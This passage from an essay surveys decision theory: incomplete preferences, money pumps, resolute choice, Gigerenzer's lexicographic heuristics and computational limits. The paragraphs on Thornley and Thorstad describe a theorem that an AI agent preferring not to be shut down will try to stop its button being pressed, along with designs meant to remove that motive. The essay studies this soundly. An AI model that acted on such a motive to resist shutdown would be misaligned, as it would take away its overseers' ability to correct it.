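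The rule doesn't prevent every kind of waste. Suppose the graduate starts with the hospital job without the bonus, and could swap it for music and then swap music for the hospital job with the bonus. If she refuses the first swap, she hasn't chosen anything worse than an option she turned down, but she ends up with £500 less than she could have had. A fuller version, which Thornley calls the Caprice Rule, also forbids an agent to settle for an option when it can see a way to get something it prefers, so she makes the first swap.

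### Petersen's theorems

Sami Petersen's *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* (2023) turned this idea into a series of theorems. Petersen calls an agent invulnerable if it never accepts a sure loss or passes up a sure gain that it could have foreseen. His rule, Dynamic Strong Maximality, applies two tests at each step to the plans still open to the agent. The first rules out any plan the agent considers worse than another, and any it considers exactly as good as one already ruled out. The second rules out any plan that was worse than another available plan at an earlier step. The agent can choose any plan that passes both tests. At the graduate's second offer, both music and the hospital job without the bonus pass the first test. The hospital job fails the second, because swapping twice was worse from the beginning than keeping the job she had.

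The agent's preferences don't even have to be transitive. Petersen requires only that they never form a cycle in which the agent likes each option at least as much as the next and strictly prefers at least one option to the next.

If the agent knows what each choice leads to, it can make a new plan at every step and still never follow a dominated one. This also holds when chance plays a part, if the probability of an event doesn't depend on what the agent plans to do afterwards. An agent that reasons backwards from the end doesn't need this condition, but Petersen shows that without the part of the rule that looks at earlier steps, such an agent can still miss a sure gain.

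These results assume that the agent has precise probabilities and knows which choices it will face. If it faces an unexpected choice, it may have already given up something better, but Petersen points out that this can also happen to an agent with complete preferences.

Petersen also asks whether the rule would gradually fill in the gaps in an agent's preferences, an effect he calls trammelling. Every option the graduate turns down rules out others, so after enough choices she might behave just like someone who could rank everything. He proves that unforeseen choices never cause trammelling if they involve only options the agent already knew about. New options can cause some, but if the options fall into ten groups, and the agent can compare options within a group but not across groups, its choice among at least ten options will always be arbitrary. The proof doesn't cover problems that combine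 unforeseen choices with chance events.

Chance creates a different difficulty for incomplete preferences. Imagine that a coin toss will decide the graduate's career, and she can choose between two arrangements:

| | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| First | Hospital | Music |
| Second | Music and £500 | Hospital and £500 |

However the coin lands, she has no preference between what the two arrangements would give her. Yet the second gives her the same chance of each career, plus £500. Francis and Gustafsson (2025), in *Stochastic Dominance for Incomplete Preferences*, argue that she is rationally required to prefer the second, so she shouldn't decide by comparing the arrangements one coin result at a time.

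*Incompleteness, Independence, and Negative Dominance* (2023) shows that incomplete preferences over a rich enough set of options bring independence into conflict with another plausible principle. Under this principle, an agent should prefer one lottery to another only if it prefers some possible outcome of the first to some possible outcome of the second. An agent that gives up completeness may therefore also have to give up either independence or this principle.

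### Would it pay to fill the gaps?

Wentworth used to think that an agent could keep such gaps without pursuing dominated strategies. He changed his mind, and in *Why Not Subagents?* (2023) he and David Lorell argue that an agent with gaps would do better to commit itself to more complete preferences.

In their example, John and David share a pizza, and each of them can veto any change of topping. David's utilities for cheese, mushroom, pepperoni, anchovy and sausage are 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4, and John's are 0, 2, 3, 1 and 4. Both prefer pepperoni to mushroom. But David likes anchovy more than both, and John likes it less than both, so as a pair they have no preference between anchovy and either of the others. They get three chances to swap their pizza for one with a randomly chosen topping.

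John vetoes any swap from mushroom to anchovy, and David vetoes any swap from anchovy to pepperoni. Wentworth and Lorell suggest that they sign a contract before the offers begin, under which John gives up his veto with some probability and David gives up his with another. Raising John's probability makes them end up with anchovy more often, and raising David's makes them end up with it less often. They can therefore choose probabilities that leave the chance of anchovy unchanged, so that the contract's only effect is to replace some mushroom pizzas with pepperoni, which both of them want.

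If they start with cheese and each offer is equally likely to be any of the five toppings, a suitable contract has John always giving up his veto and David giving up his with probability 7/9. The chances of ending up with each topping are then:

| Final topping | Both keep their vetoes | With the contract |
|---|---|---|
| Cheese | 0.8% | 0.8% |
| Mushroom | 10.4% | 5.6% |
| Anchovy | 16.8% | 16.8% |
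| Pepperoni | 23.2% | 28.0% |
| Sausage | 48.8% | 48.8% |

Each of them gains 0.048 in expected utility. Once they sign, a utility function fits the pair's choices, though it may have to rank anchovy and pepperoni equally. Wentworth and Lorell conclude that incomplete preferences of this kind are unstable, because an agent that can commit or rewrite itself has an incentive to complete them.

They admit several weaknesses. The friends think about future offers when they sign the contract but ignore those offers when they trade, which is odd unless somebody else designs their preferences. The friends also have to agree on how likely each offer is, and they may need to revise the contract as they learn more.

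Thornley replied that the loss comes from the veto rule, not the gaps. If the friends can see that an offer of pepperoni will follow an offer of anchovy, they can accept both without any contract. If they can't look ahead, they won't know what they missed, so they have no reason to change their preferences.

A designer or a training process could still change the preferences of a short-sighted agent, but Thornley shows that this doesn't always help. Suppose the agent will face one of two situations. In the first, choosing A means missing a better version of A, and in the second, choosing B means missing a better version of B. If the two situations are equally likely and the agent chooses A with probability p, it pursues a dominated strategy with probability

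0.5p + 0.5(1 − p) = 0.5,

whatever p is. A designer who makes it always choose A, or always choose B, achieves nothing. If the first situation has a probability of 60%, making the agent always choose B reduces the chance of a dominated strategy to 40%. An agent that could look ahead and followed the Caprice Rule would reduce it to zero.

This is a good answer when the agent knows which offers are coming, but less satisfying when offers are random, as with the pizza. Looking ahead then means comparing whole plans by the chances they give of each outcome. Friends who did this would see that the contract's plan is better for both of them than the veto plan, and would adopt it or another plan they couldn't both improve on. Either way, they would no longer use their vetoes as before.

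Wentworth makes a similar complaint about Petersen's rule. The agent picks a plan at the start and then behaves as though it had complete preferences that favour the plan, so in his view all the trammelling happens at once. He is right about the pizza example if the friends can randomize between plans, because any plan that they can't improve for one friend without making it worse for the other is then the best plan under some fixed weighting of their utilities.

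Petersen's defence uses a mule that can't rank a bale of hay against a bucket of water. If we see the mule walking towards the hay, we can predict that it will end up there, but this doesn't mean that it preferred the hay, because it could just as well have gone to the water. Petersen is describing the mule's pattern of choices, whereas Wentworth is describing what it does on one occasion. The axioms constrain the pattern, so Petersen's agent violates completeness without following a dominated plan. But Wentworth is right that its behaviour in any one run may not reveal the violation.

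The difference matters because Thornley wants to use gaps in preference to make AI systems easier to shut down. Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, describes Thornley's theorem about an agent that can influence whether somebody presses its shutdown button. Under six assumptions, if the agent prefers the outcome it expects with the button unpressed to the one it expects with the button pressed, it will reliably try to prevent anyone from pressing it. An agent with no preference either way would lack this motive. Wentworth worries that such an agent might still settle at the start on a plan in which the button stays unpressed, and then stop its operators from pressing it.

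### Breaking independence and keeping to a plan

Breaking independence safely is harder because an agent with Allais preferences, unlike the graduate, has a preference for departing from its plan.

The philosopher Lara Buchak gave the best-known defence of such preferences in her book *Risk and Rationality* (2013). She argues that a rational agent can care about how a gamble's outcomes are spread out, as well as about how good each one is and how likely. To calculate the risk-weighted expected utility of a gamble, we list its outcomes from worst to best, x₁ to xₙ. Then

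REU = u(x₁) + r(P₂)[u(x₂) − u(x₁)] + … + r(Pₙ)[u(xₙ) − u(xₙ₋₁)]

where Pᵢ is the probability of getting xᵢ or something better. The agent is sure of getting at least the worst outcome, so it counts that in full. It then adds each possible improvement, weighted by a function r of the probability of doing at least that well. The function r rises from r(0) = 0 to r(1) = 1, and its shape expresses the agent's attitude to risk. If r(p) = p, the formula gives ordinary expected utility. If r(p) = p², the agent is cautious, and a 50% chance of an improvement counts for only a quarter of its value.

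With r(p) = p² and one unit of utility per pound, the options in Allais's urn have these values:

- A (a 20% chance of £1,000): 0.20² × 1,000 = 40
- B (a 19% chance of £1,200): 0.19² × 1,200 = 43.3
- C (£1,000 for sure): 1,000
- D (a 99% chance of at least £1,000, including a 19% chance of £1,200): 0.99² × 1,000 + 0.19² × 200 = 987.3

The agent therefore makes Allais's choices. It would turn down D even though D is worth £1,028 on average.

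Squaring won't produce the preferences in the ticket example, because 0.10² divided by 0.11² equals (10/11)². Other functions will, such as r(p) = p/(2 − p), if $5 million is worth 1.15 times as much to the agent as $1 million. *On The Independence Axiom* lists several older theories that also relax independence, including the economist John Quiggin's 1982 rank-dependent utility, which weights probabilities much as Buchak's formula does. Buchak's main addition was to treat the weights as part of what the agent reasonably wants, rather than as a distorted view of the odds.

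An agent with such preferences will still pay the dealer who asks for his money up front, because it foresees that it would swap its 10% chance of $5 million for a sure $1 million if the ticket turned out to be numbered 11 or lower.

The philosopher Edward McClennen's theory of resolute choice, published in 1990, describes how the agent can avoid this loss. A resolute agent compares complete plans at the beginning, adopts the best one, and carries it out even if it later prefers to do something else. Here the best plan is to refuse both to pay and to accept the million, so the agent keeps its original gamble.

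*On The Independence Axiom* uses a result that the economist Peter Hammond proved in 1988 to explain what a resolute agent gives up. Hammond showed that an agent must satisfy independence if it carries out the plans it makes and its choice at any point depends only on what is still possible. A resolute agent meets the first condition but not the second, because outcomes that are no longer possible still influence what it does. The post argues that this is no more irrational than keeping any other commitment that has become inconvenient.

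The post also claims that an agent can avoid money pumps by predicting its own later choices and planning around them. This works against the simple pumps, but the dealer who asks for payment up front makes his $1,000 from an agent that plans this way.

*Money-Pump Arguments* includes resolute choice among the standard objections to money pumps. Gustafsson rejects it mainly because it requires agents to act against their own preferences. When the ticket is 11 or lower, the resolute agent turns down a certain million, which it now prefers, for a gamble with a one in eleven chance of nothing. Its preferences are supposed to cover everything it cares about, so Gustafsson says that if it prefers the million all things considered, refusing it is irrational.

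A defender can reply that the plan was the best way to get what the agent wanted. Gustafsson accepts that this may be a good reason to adopt the plan, but denies that it is a reason to follow it after the draw, when the agent could simply take a million dollars instead. The agent could change its preferences to fit the plan, but then it would no longer have the preferences that the money pump was meant to discredit. It could also say that it values keeping to a plan for its own sake, but Gustafsson considers this no better than caring about sunk costs.

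These objections to the agent's rationality don't show that it gets worse results. The resolute agent saves $1,000 and gets the gamble it wanted at the outset. Rabinowicz, who invented a money pump himself, questions whether being exploitable proves that an agent is irrational. He also considers resolute choice as an alternative to backward reasoning.

The more practical difficulty is turning down the million when the time comes. A person may not manage it, though a machine built to follow its plans might. An agent also can't rely on a plan when it gets an offer it never thought of.

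### A counterexample to the general claim

Even if none of the theorems people cite proves the premise, another theorem might. *Let’s look for coherence theorems* states a precise version of the premise, for a single player who knows the rules but not the hidden facts, and proves that version false.

The counterexample is a guessing game about a hidden whole number. You can refuse to play or name a number. You lose if you name the hidden number and win if you name any other. You prefer winning to refusing, and refusing to losing.

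Refusing isn't dominated. Whatever number you might name, it could be the hidden one, and in that case you would have done better to refuse. But no expected utility maximizer would ever refuse. Let a be the utility you gain by winning instead of refusing, let b be the utility you lose by losing instead of refusing, and let pₖ be the probability you give to k being the hidden number. Naming k has a higher expected utility than refusing if

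(1 − pₖ)a > pₖb, or equivalently pₖ < a/(a + b).

The probabilities of infinitely many numbers can't add up to more than 1, so some of those probabilities must be small enough to satisfy this. Refusing is therefore undominated, yet no probabilities and utilities make it the best choice.

The proof depends on there being infinitely many numbers. If there were only 1,000, all equally likely, refusing would maximize expected utility for anyone who thought losing was more than 999 times as bad as winning was good. In the formal version, the player names a number by counting up one move at a time, so the game has no fixed limit on its length. According to the post, the claim does hold for games decided by a single move, by the complete class theorem. For longer games with a fixed limit on the number of moves, the question is open. One commenter suspects that as environments become more complex,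 the undominated strategies come to resemble expected utility maximization, but no one in the discussion has a proof.

### Undominated and badly off

Another commenter on the post objects that refusing to play is undominated only because it is *possible* to lose. By the same test, turning down every bet is undominated, however favourable the odds, and so is keeping all your savings in a drawer because any investment might fail. The post's author replies that the complete class theorem uses this test too, and that a stricter one would have to mention the odds, when the point was to show that agents must reason about odds at all. That is a fair defence of using the test to prove theorems, but the test is a poor measure of success.

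Thornley's rule can also lead to bad results when an agent doesn't know what is coming. A commenter imagines a woman who turns down her first suitor and finds that all the later ones are worse. Because of the rule, she refuses them too and never marries. If she has no preference between being single and being married, she hasn't pursued a dominated strategy. The commenter suspects that an agent can avoid dominated strategies just by having many gaps in its preferences, since it then has fewer ways to end up with something it likes less.

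Thorstad raises a related concern about AI systems designed to accept shutdown, including those in later work by Thornley and colleagues. He argues that these designs impose a high "safety tax", meaning the systems perform worse. Petersen's theorems don't rule this out, because they guarantee only that an agent won't follow a plan when it prefers another available plan.

An agent's own preferences determine which strategies are dominated, but its success depends on an objective that somebody fixes in advance. If we judge the graduate by lifetime earnings, we can rank every job she could take, including those she can't rank herself. She might follow Thornley's rule throughout her career and still accept a few hundred pounds less each time she faces two jobs she can't compare. Nobody will have exploited her, and she may have no regrets, but a colleague who got the same offers and always took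 the higher salary will have earned more.

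## The case that success depends on fit with the environment

We can judge the graduate by her earnings without asking whether her preferences are consistent. Some psychologists want to judge all decision-making this way, by how well a procedure works in the environment where people use it. The idea goes back to Herbert Simon, an economist and psychologist who compared the mind and its environment to the two blades of a pair of scissors. In *The Bias Bias in Behavioral Economics*, Gigerenzer (2018) recalls that Simon urged economists to give up models in which people act as if they maximized expected utility and study how people actually decide when they don't know what might happen.

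Gerd Gigerenzer, Ralph Hertwig and their colleagues call a procedure ecologically rational to the degree that it suits the structure of its environment, so no procedure is rational everywhere. They judge procedures by goals such as accuracy, speed and using little information, and value consistency only if it helps achieve those goals.

Gigerenzer (2019), in *Axiomatic rationality and ecological rationality*, gives an example from business. Experienced managers often decide whether a customer is still active by checking whether he has bought anything in the last nine months. Two marketing researchers, Wübben and von Wangenheim, tested this rule against a standard statistical model that estimates each customer's probability of buying again. The nine-month rule predicted more accurately, although the model used all the same information and more.

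### Small worlds

Gigerenzer accepts the axioms as a guide to choice, but only in what Savage called a small world, where the agent knows every possible state of the world and every possible consequence of its actions. A lottery with stated prizes and odds is a small world. Savage gave two examples of problems outside his theory, playing chess and planning a picnic. Chess has about 10¹²⁰ possible games, too many for any player to list. The difficulty with the picnic is instead that nobody can foresee everything that might go wrong.

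This is a reasonable warning against trusting a calculation just because it is optimal on paper. An investor can use the economist Harry Markowitz's formula to find the best mix of assets, but she has to estimate the inputs from past prices. Gigerenzer cites a 2009 study by DeMiguel and colleagues in which splitting the money equally among the assets could earn better returns. The formula gives the best mix if the estimates are right, but they may be poor.

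The axioms may still have some force outside a small world. The academic with circular preferences about jobs can lose money to his dean even if he can't list every possible future, because he only has to know which of two jobs he would take.

Gigerenzer also argues that outside small worlds nobody can check whether their preferences are consistent. Ranking the ten websites that existed in 1992 by preference took 45 pairwise comparisons. By 2016 there were more than a billion websites, and ranking them would take around 10¹⁸ comparisons. But an agent can be consistent without checking. Someone who always prefers the faster of two websites has a complete and transitive ranking of them all without comparing any pair in advance.

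### Take-the-best

Many of the procedures Gigerenzer studies are lexicographic, meaning they compare options the way a dictionary orders words. The first letter determines the order of two words unless they share it, in which case the second letter does, and so on.

The best known is take-the-best, which Gigerenzer and Daniel Goldstein published in 1996. It predicts which of two things scores higher on some measure, such as which of two cities has more inhabitants. It uses cues, which are facts that tend to go with a higher score. In the simplest version each cue is a yes-or-no matter, and the procedure has three steps:

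1. Look at the cues one at a time, starting with the most valid.
2. Stop at the first cue on which the two cities differ.
3. Pick the city that this cue favours, and ignore all the other cues.

The validity of a cue is C/(C + W), where C is the number of pairs in which it points to the right answer and W is the number in which it points to the wrong one. Suppose we use having a university as a cue to which of two cities has more people. If only one city has a university in 50 of the pairs, and that city is the larger one in 40 of those, the cue's validity is 40/50, or 0.8.

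Now take two cities that we know less about, with the cues in order of validity:

| | Airport | University | Top football club |
|---|---|---|---|
| City X | No | Yes | No |
| City Y | No | No | Yes |

Neither has an airport, so we check next for a university. X has one and Y doesn't, so we pick X without considering football.

Gigerenzer cites studies in which police officers, airport customs officers and burglars seemed to decide this way. The decision analysts Ralph Keeney and Howard Raiffa called lexicographic rules "naively simple". Such a rule ignores valid information and any overlap between cues, as when cities with airports also tend to have universities. Keeney and Raiffa judged the rules without testing how well they perform.

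### The contests

Jean Czerlinski, Gigerenzer and Goldstein tested the procedures in 1999. *The Robust Beauty of Ordinary Information* (Katsikopoulos, Schooler and Hertwig, 2010) summarizes the design and the results. The test used 20 data sets from fields such as biology, economics and sociology. The researchers split each data set in half, fitted every procedure to one half, and used it to predict every pairwise comparison in the other. They repeated this 1,000 times with different splits.

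The main rival was linear regression, which weights each cue to fit the known cases as closely as possible and picks the option with the higher weighted sum. Naive Bayes combines the validities of all the cues into a probability. Tallying counts the cues in favour of each option. Minimalist works like take-the-best, except that it looks at the cues in random order. Many cues were numbers, such as average temperature, so in some runs the researchers reduced them to "high" or "low". Guessing would be right 50% of the time.

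| Procedure | Cues reduced to high or low | Original cues |
|---|---|---|
| Minimalist | 65% | – |
| Regression | 68% | 76% |
| Tallying | 69% | – |
| Take-the-best | 71% | 76% |
| Naive Bayes | 73% | – |

Take-the-best beat regression when both had crude cues, and tied with it when both had the full numbers. The tie is still impressive because two objects almost always differ on a numerical cue, so take-the-best usually decides on its first cue alone.

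One might object that take-the-best is simple only after someone has done the hard work of ordering the cues. The psychologists Peter Juslin and Magnus Persson calculated that ordering nine cues for 83 German cities takes 30,627 comparisons, nine for each of the 3,403 pairs of cities.

Katsikopoulos and colleagues answered this by giving the procedures much less to learn from. They used 19 of the same data sets, let each procedure see between two and ten objects, and repeated every test 5,000 times. With two objects, tallying did slightly better than take-the-best. With three to ten, take-the-best using the original cues did best, and with five or more it beat the runner-up by at least five percentage points. It reached 74% after seven objects, close to the 76% it reached after seeing half the data set. Regression with the original cues needed nine objects to overtake tallying.

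Getting the order of the cues right hardly mattered. The correlation between how accurately the cues were ordered from a sample and how well take-the-best then predicted was never above 0.2. Knowing the direction of each cue, such as whether high unemployment goes with more or less homelessness, mattered much more. With samples of two objects, the correlation between getting the directions right and predicting well was between 0.6 and 0.7. Even a sample of two is enough to infer a cue's direction correctly about 60% of the time, and with a sample of ten this rises to about 80%. People also have a fair idea of the directions before they see any data. When Katsikopoulos and colleagues gave take-the-best the directions that their participants guessed for ten of the data sets, in most of them it did about as well as if it had learned from half the objects.

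Take-the-best doesn't always win. In 2003, Nick Chater and colleagues tested it on the German cities against a neural network and several other learning methods. It matched or beat them when the training set held at most 40% of the cities, and lost when it held more. Gigerenzer cites later comparisons in which it did as well as or better than newer machine learning methods, including random forests, but he too makes an exception for very large samples.

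### Why ignoring information can help

At first sight it is strange that a procedure can predict better by using less. People usually assume that a shortcut saves effort and costs accuracy. Gigerenzer thinks this holds when the best answer can be calculated, but not necessarily when a procedure has to learn from a limited sample. He explains the difference with a standard result from statistics:

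prediction error = bias² + variance + noise

Imagine many people each draw a random sample and use the same procedure to estimate some quantity. Bias is the distance between their average estimate and the truth. Variance measures how much their estimates differ because their samples differ. Noise is the part of the error that no procedure can remove.

Gigerenzer compares this to darts. One player's darts all land close together, slightly left of the bull's eye. Another player's darts are centred on the bull's eye but scattered across the board. The second player has no bias, yet the first player's darts may land closer to the target on average.

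Suppose a procedure ignores the data and always gives an estimate that is 3 units too low. It has no variance, so apart from noise its mean squared error is 3² = 9. A second procedure averages n observations, each with a variance of 25. It has no bias, so its error is 25/n. That is 25 with one observation and 12.5 with two, so the fixed estimate is more accurate. With three observations the average's error falls to 8.3, and from then on the average is more accurate.

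In the contests between regression and take-the-best, regression has to estimate a weight for every cue and allow for overlap between cues, and a handful of objects provides too little data to do this reliably. Take-the-best estimates only the direction of each cue and the order in which to use them, so its predictions vary less from sample to sample. This advantage disappears as samples grow and the variance of regression shrinks.

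Using prior beliefs can also reduce variance, without ignoring information. With a sample of two objects, naive Bayes scored 50%, no better than guessing. A cue that had been right once got a validity of 1 and a cue that had been wrong once got 0, and because the method multiplies validities together, a single zero cancelled the evidence from the other cues. When Katsikopoulos and colleagues changed the validity formula to (C + 1)/(C + W + 2), which amounts to starting from a mild prior belief that each cue is worthless, the score rose to 58%. That was still below take-the-best, but the improvement suggests that regression did poorly in these contests partly because it used no prior beliefs, and expected utility theory doesn't require agents to do without them.

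Low variance is no help if the bias is large, so Gigerenzer also asks when take-the-best has no more bias than a linear rule, meaning one that adds up weighted cues. He gives three conditions:

- Each cue's true weight is greater than the weights of all later cues put together, as with 1, ½, ¼ and ⅛. The later cues can then never overturn the first one that differs.
- One option is at least as good as the other on every cue and better on some.
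- One option is at least as good on the running total of its cues at every point, and better at some point. With cues 1, 0, 1 against 0, 1, 0, the running totals are 1, 1, 2 against 0, 1, 1, so the first option wins under any weights that decline from left to right.

In 2013, Özgür Şimşek measured how often at least one of these conditions holds in 51 data sets from fields including medicine, ecology, engineering and business. Each data set had between 12 and 601 objects. In the median data set, at least one condition held for 90% of the pairs of objects. When she reduced the cues to high and low, the median rose to 97%.

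Gigerenzer concludes that people *ought* to use take-the-best rather than a linear rule where the conditions hold. Someone facing a new problem may not know whether they hold, because the first condition refers to the true weights, and learning those was the original difficulty. Şimşek's result makes this less worrying, because it suggests that a person who assumes the conditions hold will usually be right.

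### Does take-the-best break the axioms?

Gigerenzer presents these results as a success for procedures that violate the norms of rational choice. He says that no utility function can represent lexicographic choices. This is true if the cues can take any numerical value and the smallest difference on the first outweighs every difference on the second, because then no weight on the first cue is large enough to reproduce the choices. The man who won't accept any risk of death for a £20 note has preferences of this kind, which violate continuity.

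When cues are yes-or-no and checked in a fixed order, take-the-best ranks every pair exactly as a weighted sum does, so its choices are complete and transitive. Suppose the three city cues have weights of 1, ½ and ¼, with yes counting as 1 and no as 0. City X then scores ½ and City Y scores ¼, so the weighted sum picks X, as take-the-best does. This works for any number of cues if each weight is half the one before, because the first cue on which two cities differ adds its full weight to one of them, and all the later cues together add up to less than that. Even with numerical cues, any finite list of objects has some smallest gap on each cue, so weights that fall steeply enough will reproduce the ranking.

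The contests don't test independence or continuity, because those axioms concern lotteries and the task was to say which of two objects scored higher. And if a lexicographic rule and a linear rule agree on 90% of pairs, as in Şimşek's figures, the lexicographic rule can't owe much of its success to choosing differently.

Take-the-best is unusual in its procedure, which the axioms don't constrain. It is good evidence that a simple procedure can beat a complicated one, but not that inconsistent choices can beat consistent ones. Arkes and colleagues point out that someone can also follow one rule throughout and still make inconsistent choices, as the polite guest does with apples.

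One strategy, Minimalist, could produce cycles because it draws the cues in a fresh random order for each comparison. It may rank X above Y because of the university, Y above Z because of the football club, and Z above X because of the airport. It scored 65%, the lowest of all the strategies, compared with 71% for take-the-best using the same cues. This isn't a clean test of inconsistency either, because the random order also discards the sample's information about which cues are best.

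### A rule that really does go in circles

Gigerenzer notes that variants of the stopping rule can make lexicographic choices systematically intransitive. The psychologist Amos Tversky studied a rule of this kind, in which a small difference on the first cue doesn't count. Suppose a buyer takes the product with the higher quality score if the gap is more than 5 points, and otherwise takes the cheaper one. She is choosing among three:

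| | Quality | Price |
|---|---|---|
| A | 50 | £10 |
| B | 54 | £12 |
| C | 58 | £14 |

The gap between A and B is 4 points, so she takes A because it is cheaper. The gap between B and C is also 4 points, so she takes B. But the gap between A and C is 8 points, so she takes C. She therefore prefers A to B, B to C and C to A.

The rule makes some sense if quality scores are unreliable, because a 4-point gap may not reflect a real difference, while an 8-point gap probably does. But she could allow for unreliable scores without having cyclic preferences, by counting each point of difference as half a point.

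To count the mistakes in her cycle, suppose that each point of quality is really worth a fixed amount. Moving from A to B, or from B to C, adds 4 points for £2, and moving from A to C adds 8 points for £4, so each extra point always costs 50p. If a point is worth more than that, she should always take the better product, and if it is worth less, the cheaper one. She takes the better product only when choosing between A and C, so she makes two mistakes in the first case and one in the second.

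The same is true of any cycle. If an objective gives every option a fixed score and no two scores are equal, the right choices follow the order of the scores, so at least one choice in a cycle must be wrong. But becoming consistent may not help her. Suppose a point is worth less than 50p, so that she gets two of the three choices right. If she doesn't know which one is wrong and reverses one at random, she has a one in three chance of getting all three right and a two in three chance of getting only one right. On average she would get 1.67 choices right, down from two.

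A cycle can't be the best possible set of choices when each option has a fixed score, but it could be if an option's score depended on what else was on offer.

### The hungry animal

Houston, McNamara and Steer (2007), in *Violations of transitivity under fitness maximization*, describe such a case. An animal is trying to survive the winter. It uses one unit of energy in each period, starves if its reserves fall to zero, and can store at most 40 units. In each period it chooses a patch in which to look for food, and if it succeeds it gains two units. There are three kinds of patch, for which Arkes and colleagues give these figures:

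| Patch | Chance of finding food | Chance of being killed by a predator |
|---|---|---|
| A | 50% | None |
| B | 55% | 1 in 100,000 |
| C | 75% | 1 in 100,000 |

Each environment has two of the three patches. When the animal's reserves are between 15 and 38, it is most likely to survive if it chooses B over A, C over B, and A over C.

C beats B because it has more food and is no more dangerous. The other two choices depend on what the animal can do if its luck turns. In each period its reserves rise by one unit or fall by one. If it stays in a patch where it finds food with probability p, and we ignore predators and the limit on storage, its chance of ever starving from a reserve of x units is

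((1 − p)/p)ˣ

From a reserve of 15, that is (1/3)¹⁵ in patch C, or about 1 in 14 million. In patch B it is (9/11)¹⁵, or about 1 in 20.

An animal with A and C available can therefore stay in A, where it is safe from predators, and move to C only if its reserves run low. An animal with A and B can't wait, because B is too poor a food source to restore low reserves reliably. It has to use B early and build up a large reserve. The first animal chooses A over C partly because C remains available. Houston and colleagues describe the unchosen option as a kind of insurance against a run of bad luck.

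We can check that this is what causes the cycle by taking the insurance away. Suppose the animal chooses between two patches once, and afterwards faces the same future whichever two they were. Let V(x) be its chance of surviving the rest of the winter with reserves of x. The value of a patch with food probability p and predation probability q is then

(1 − q)[pV(x + 1) + (1 − p)V(x − 1)]

This gives each patch a single number at any level of reserves, and a ranking by those numbers can't form a cycle. In the original model, V is different for each pair of patches because the animal will continue to have those two to choose from, and the cycle depends on that difference.

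### What consistency would cost the animal

Arkes and colleagues conclude that respecting transitivity would put an animal at a disadvantage and is not worth dying for. Their figures support this only in part. At reserves of 15 to 38, the animal could break the cycle by reversing any one of its three choices, and a rough calculation suggests that the harm from doing so would differ greatly depending on which choice it reversed.

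If it took C over A, it would spend about a third of its time in C instead of about 4%, and its risk of death in each period would rise from roughly 1 in 2.7 million to 1 in 300,000. If it took A over B, starvation would cut its average survival in that environment from about 74,000 periods to fewer than 6,000.

But if the animal chose B over C, its risk of death would rise by less than a thousandth of one per cent, because the two patches are equally dangerous and it could still move to C whenever its reserves fell below 15. It would then rank B above A and A above C, which is transitive. So the best strategy in this model contains a cycle, but a transitive strategy does so nearly as well that natural selection would barely favour one over the other. The gap might be larger with other numbers. Houston and colleagues suspect that cycles like this arise under many common conditions in nature.

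If we call the animal's options "A", "B" and "C", its choices are intransitive. But its objective is survival, so the outcomes are living and dying, and it is really choosing a plan for using both patches. If survival has a utility of 1 and death a utility of 0, a plan's expected utility is the chance of surviving with it. In every environment the animal follows the plan with the highest chance, so it maximizes expected utility over its whole life. The violation appears only when we look at single choices and leave out the patch that stays available. This way of describing the choices isn't ad hoc, because survival was the objective from the start.

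It also explains why a trader couldn't use the cycle as a money pump. To charge the animal for swapping C for A, he would have to take C away. An animal left with only A would eventually starve, so it would refuse the trade.

McNamara, Trimmer and Houston, in *Natural selection can favour 'irrational' behaviour* (2014), found a similar effect in an animal that maximizes its rate of gain when options can disappear and come back. The University of Bristol's *Inconsistent preferences can be preferred by natural selection* explains the result with a property developer who renovates one house at a time. Suppose she has four months. House A would take one month and earn her £10,000, and house B would take all four and earn £30,000. If these are the only two, she buys B. Now suppose house C is also for sale, and would take three months and earn £25,000. If C will still be for sale next month and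 A won't, her best plan is to buy A now and C afterwards, for a total of £35,000. Adding C makes her switch from B to A, which breaks the same consistency condition that Sen's polite guest breaks, even though she maximizes her profit in both cases.

A discussion under the forum post *The non-Independence of superficially-Irrelevant Alternatives* also concludes that the behaviour in this research appears to violate the axioms, while the strategy behind it maximizes utility. This defence doesn't work for Tversky's buyer if she makes each purchase only once and the product she turns down is of no use to her later. In that case, A is worth the same to her whether the alternative is B or C, so her cycle is real and at least one of her three choices is a mistake.

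## The case from limited computation and noise

Tversky's buyer could escape her cycle by deciding what a point of quality is worth to her and using that price every time. This is easy with three products but much harder for someone who faces hundreds of choices that affect one another. In *Computationally Tractable Choice*, the economist Modibo Camara (2021) argues that such a person can sometimes guarantee herself a decent result only by breaking the VNM axioms.

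### Too many combinations

His standard example is an investor who makes many risky decisions at once, such as whether to buy each of n shares. Each decision has only a few options, and her choice in one doesn't restrict her choices in the others. If she wants to maximize the expected square root of her total income, she can't judge one share without knowing what else she holds, because an extra pound is worth less to her when her other shares have done well. With two options per decision, she has 2ⁿ combinations to compare. For 98 decisions that is about 3 × 10²⁹, and a computer that checked a billion combinations a second would need ten trillion years.

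Computer scientists call a problem tractable if some program can solve it in polynomial time, meaning its running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the length of the problem's description. If the time grows with the square of the length, a problem twice as long takes four times as long to solve. If the time doubles with each added decision, going from 100 decisions to 200 multiplies it by about 10³⁰. The standard is generous, because a problem counts as tractable even if the running time of the fastest program grows with the hundredth power of the length, which would be too slow to use in practice. This suits Camara, who wants to rule out only choices that no program could plausibly make.

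Checking every combination is slow, and there is probably no fast alternative. For example, suppose a host has to decide whether to serve each of many dishes. Every guest has made two requests, such as "serve fish" and "no mushrooms", and will be happy if the host grants at least one. Nobody knows a polynomial-time method that always finds the dinner that makes the most guests happy.

Now suppose someone bets on a guest drawn at random. For each dish, she must take either a ticket that pays £1 if the guest asked for the dish or one that pays £1 if the guest asked not to have it. Suppose also that she has a use for only one pound, so she cares only whether at least one ticket pays. The tickets that maximize her expected utility then correspond to the dinner that makes the most guests happy. If she could always find the best tickets in polynomial time, she could also solve the host's problem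 in polynomial time.

The host's problem is called MAX 2-SAT, and a polynomial-time method for solving it would give us one for hundreds of other notoriously hard problems. The conjecture that no such method exists is called P ≠ NP. In a 2018 poll of theoretical computer scientists, 88% said they believed it.

Camara proves that a similar construction works for every utility function that treats all sources of income alike, unless the function is additively separable, meaning that it has the form

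u(x) = u₁(x₁) + u₂(x₂) + … + uₙ(xₙ)

where xᵢ is the result of decision i. With a function like this, the investor can make each decision without thinking about the others, so 98 decisions take only 98 small comparisons. It follows that if P ≠ NP, anyone who treats all sources alike, satisfies the axioms and always decides in polynomial time must choose as if she took each decision separately. Economists call this narrow choice bracketing.

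### What bracketing does to people

The psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman showed in 1981 how bracketing can go wrong. You have to make two choices:

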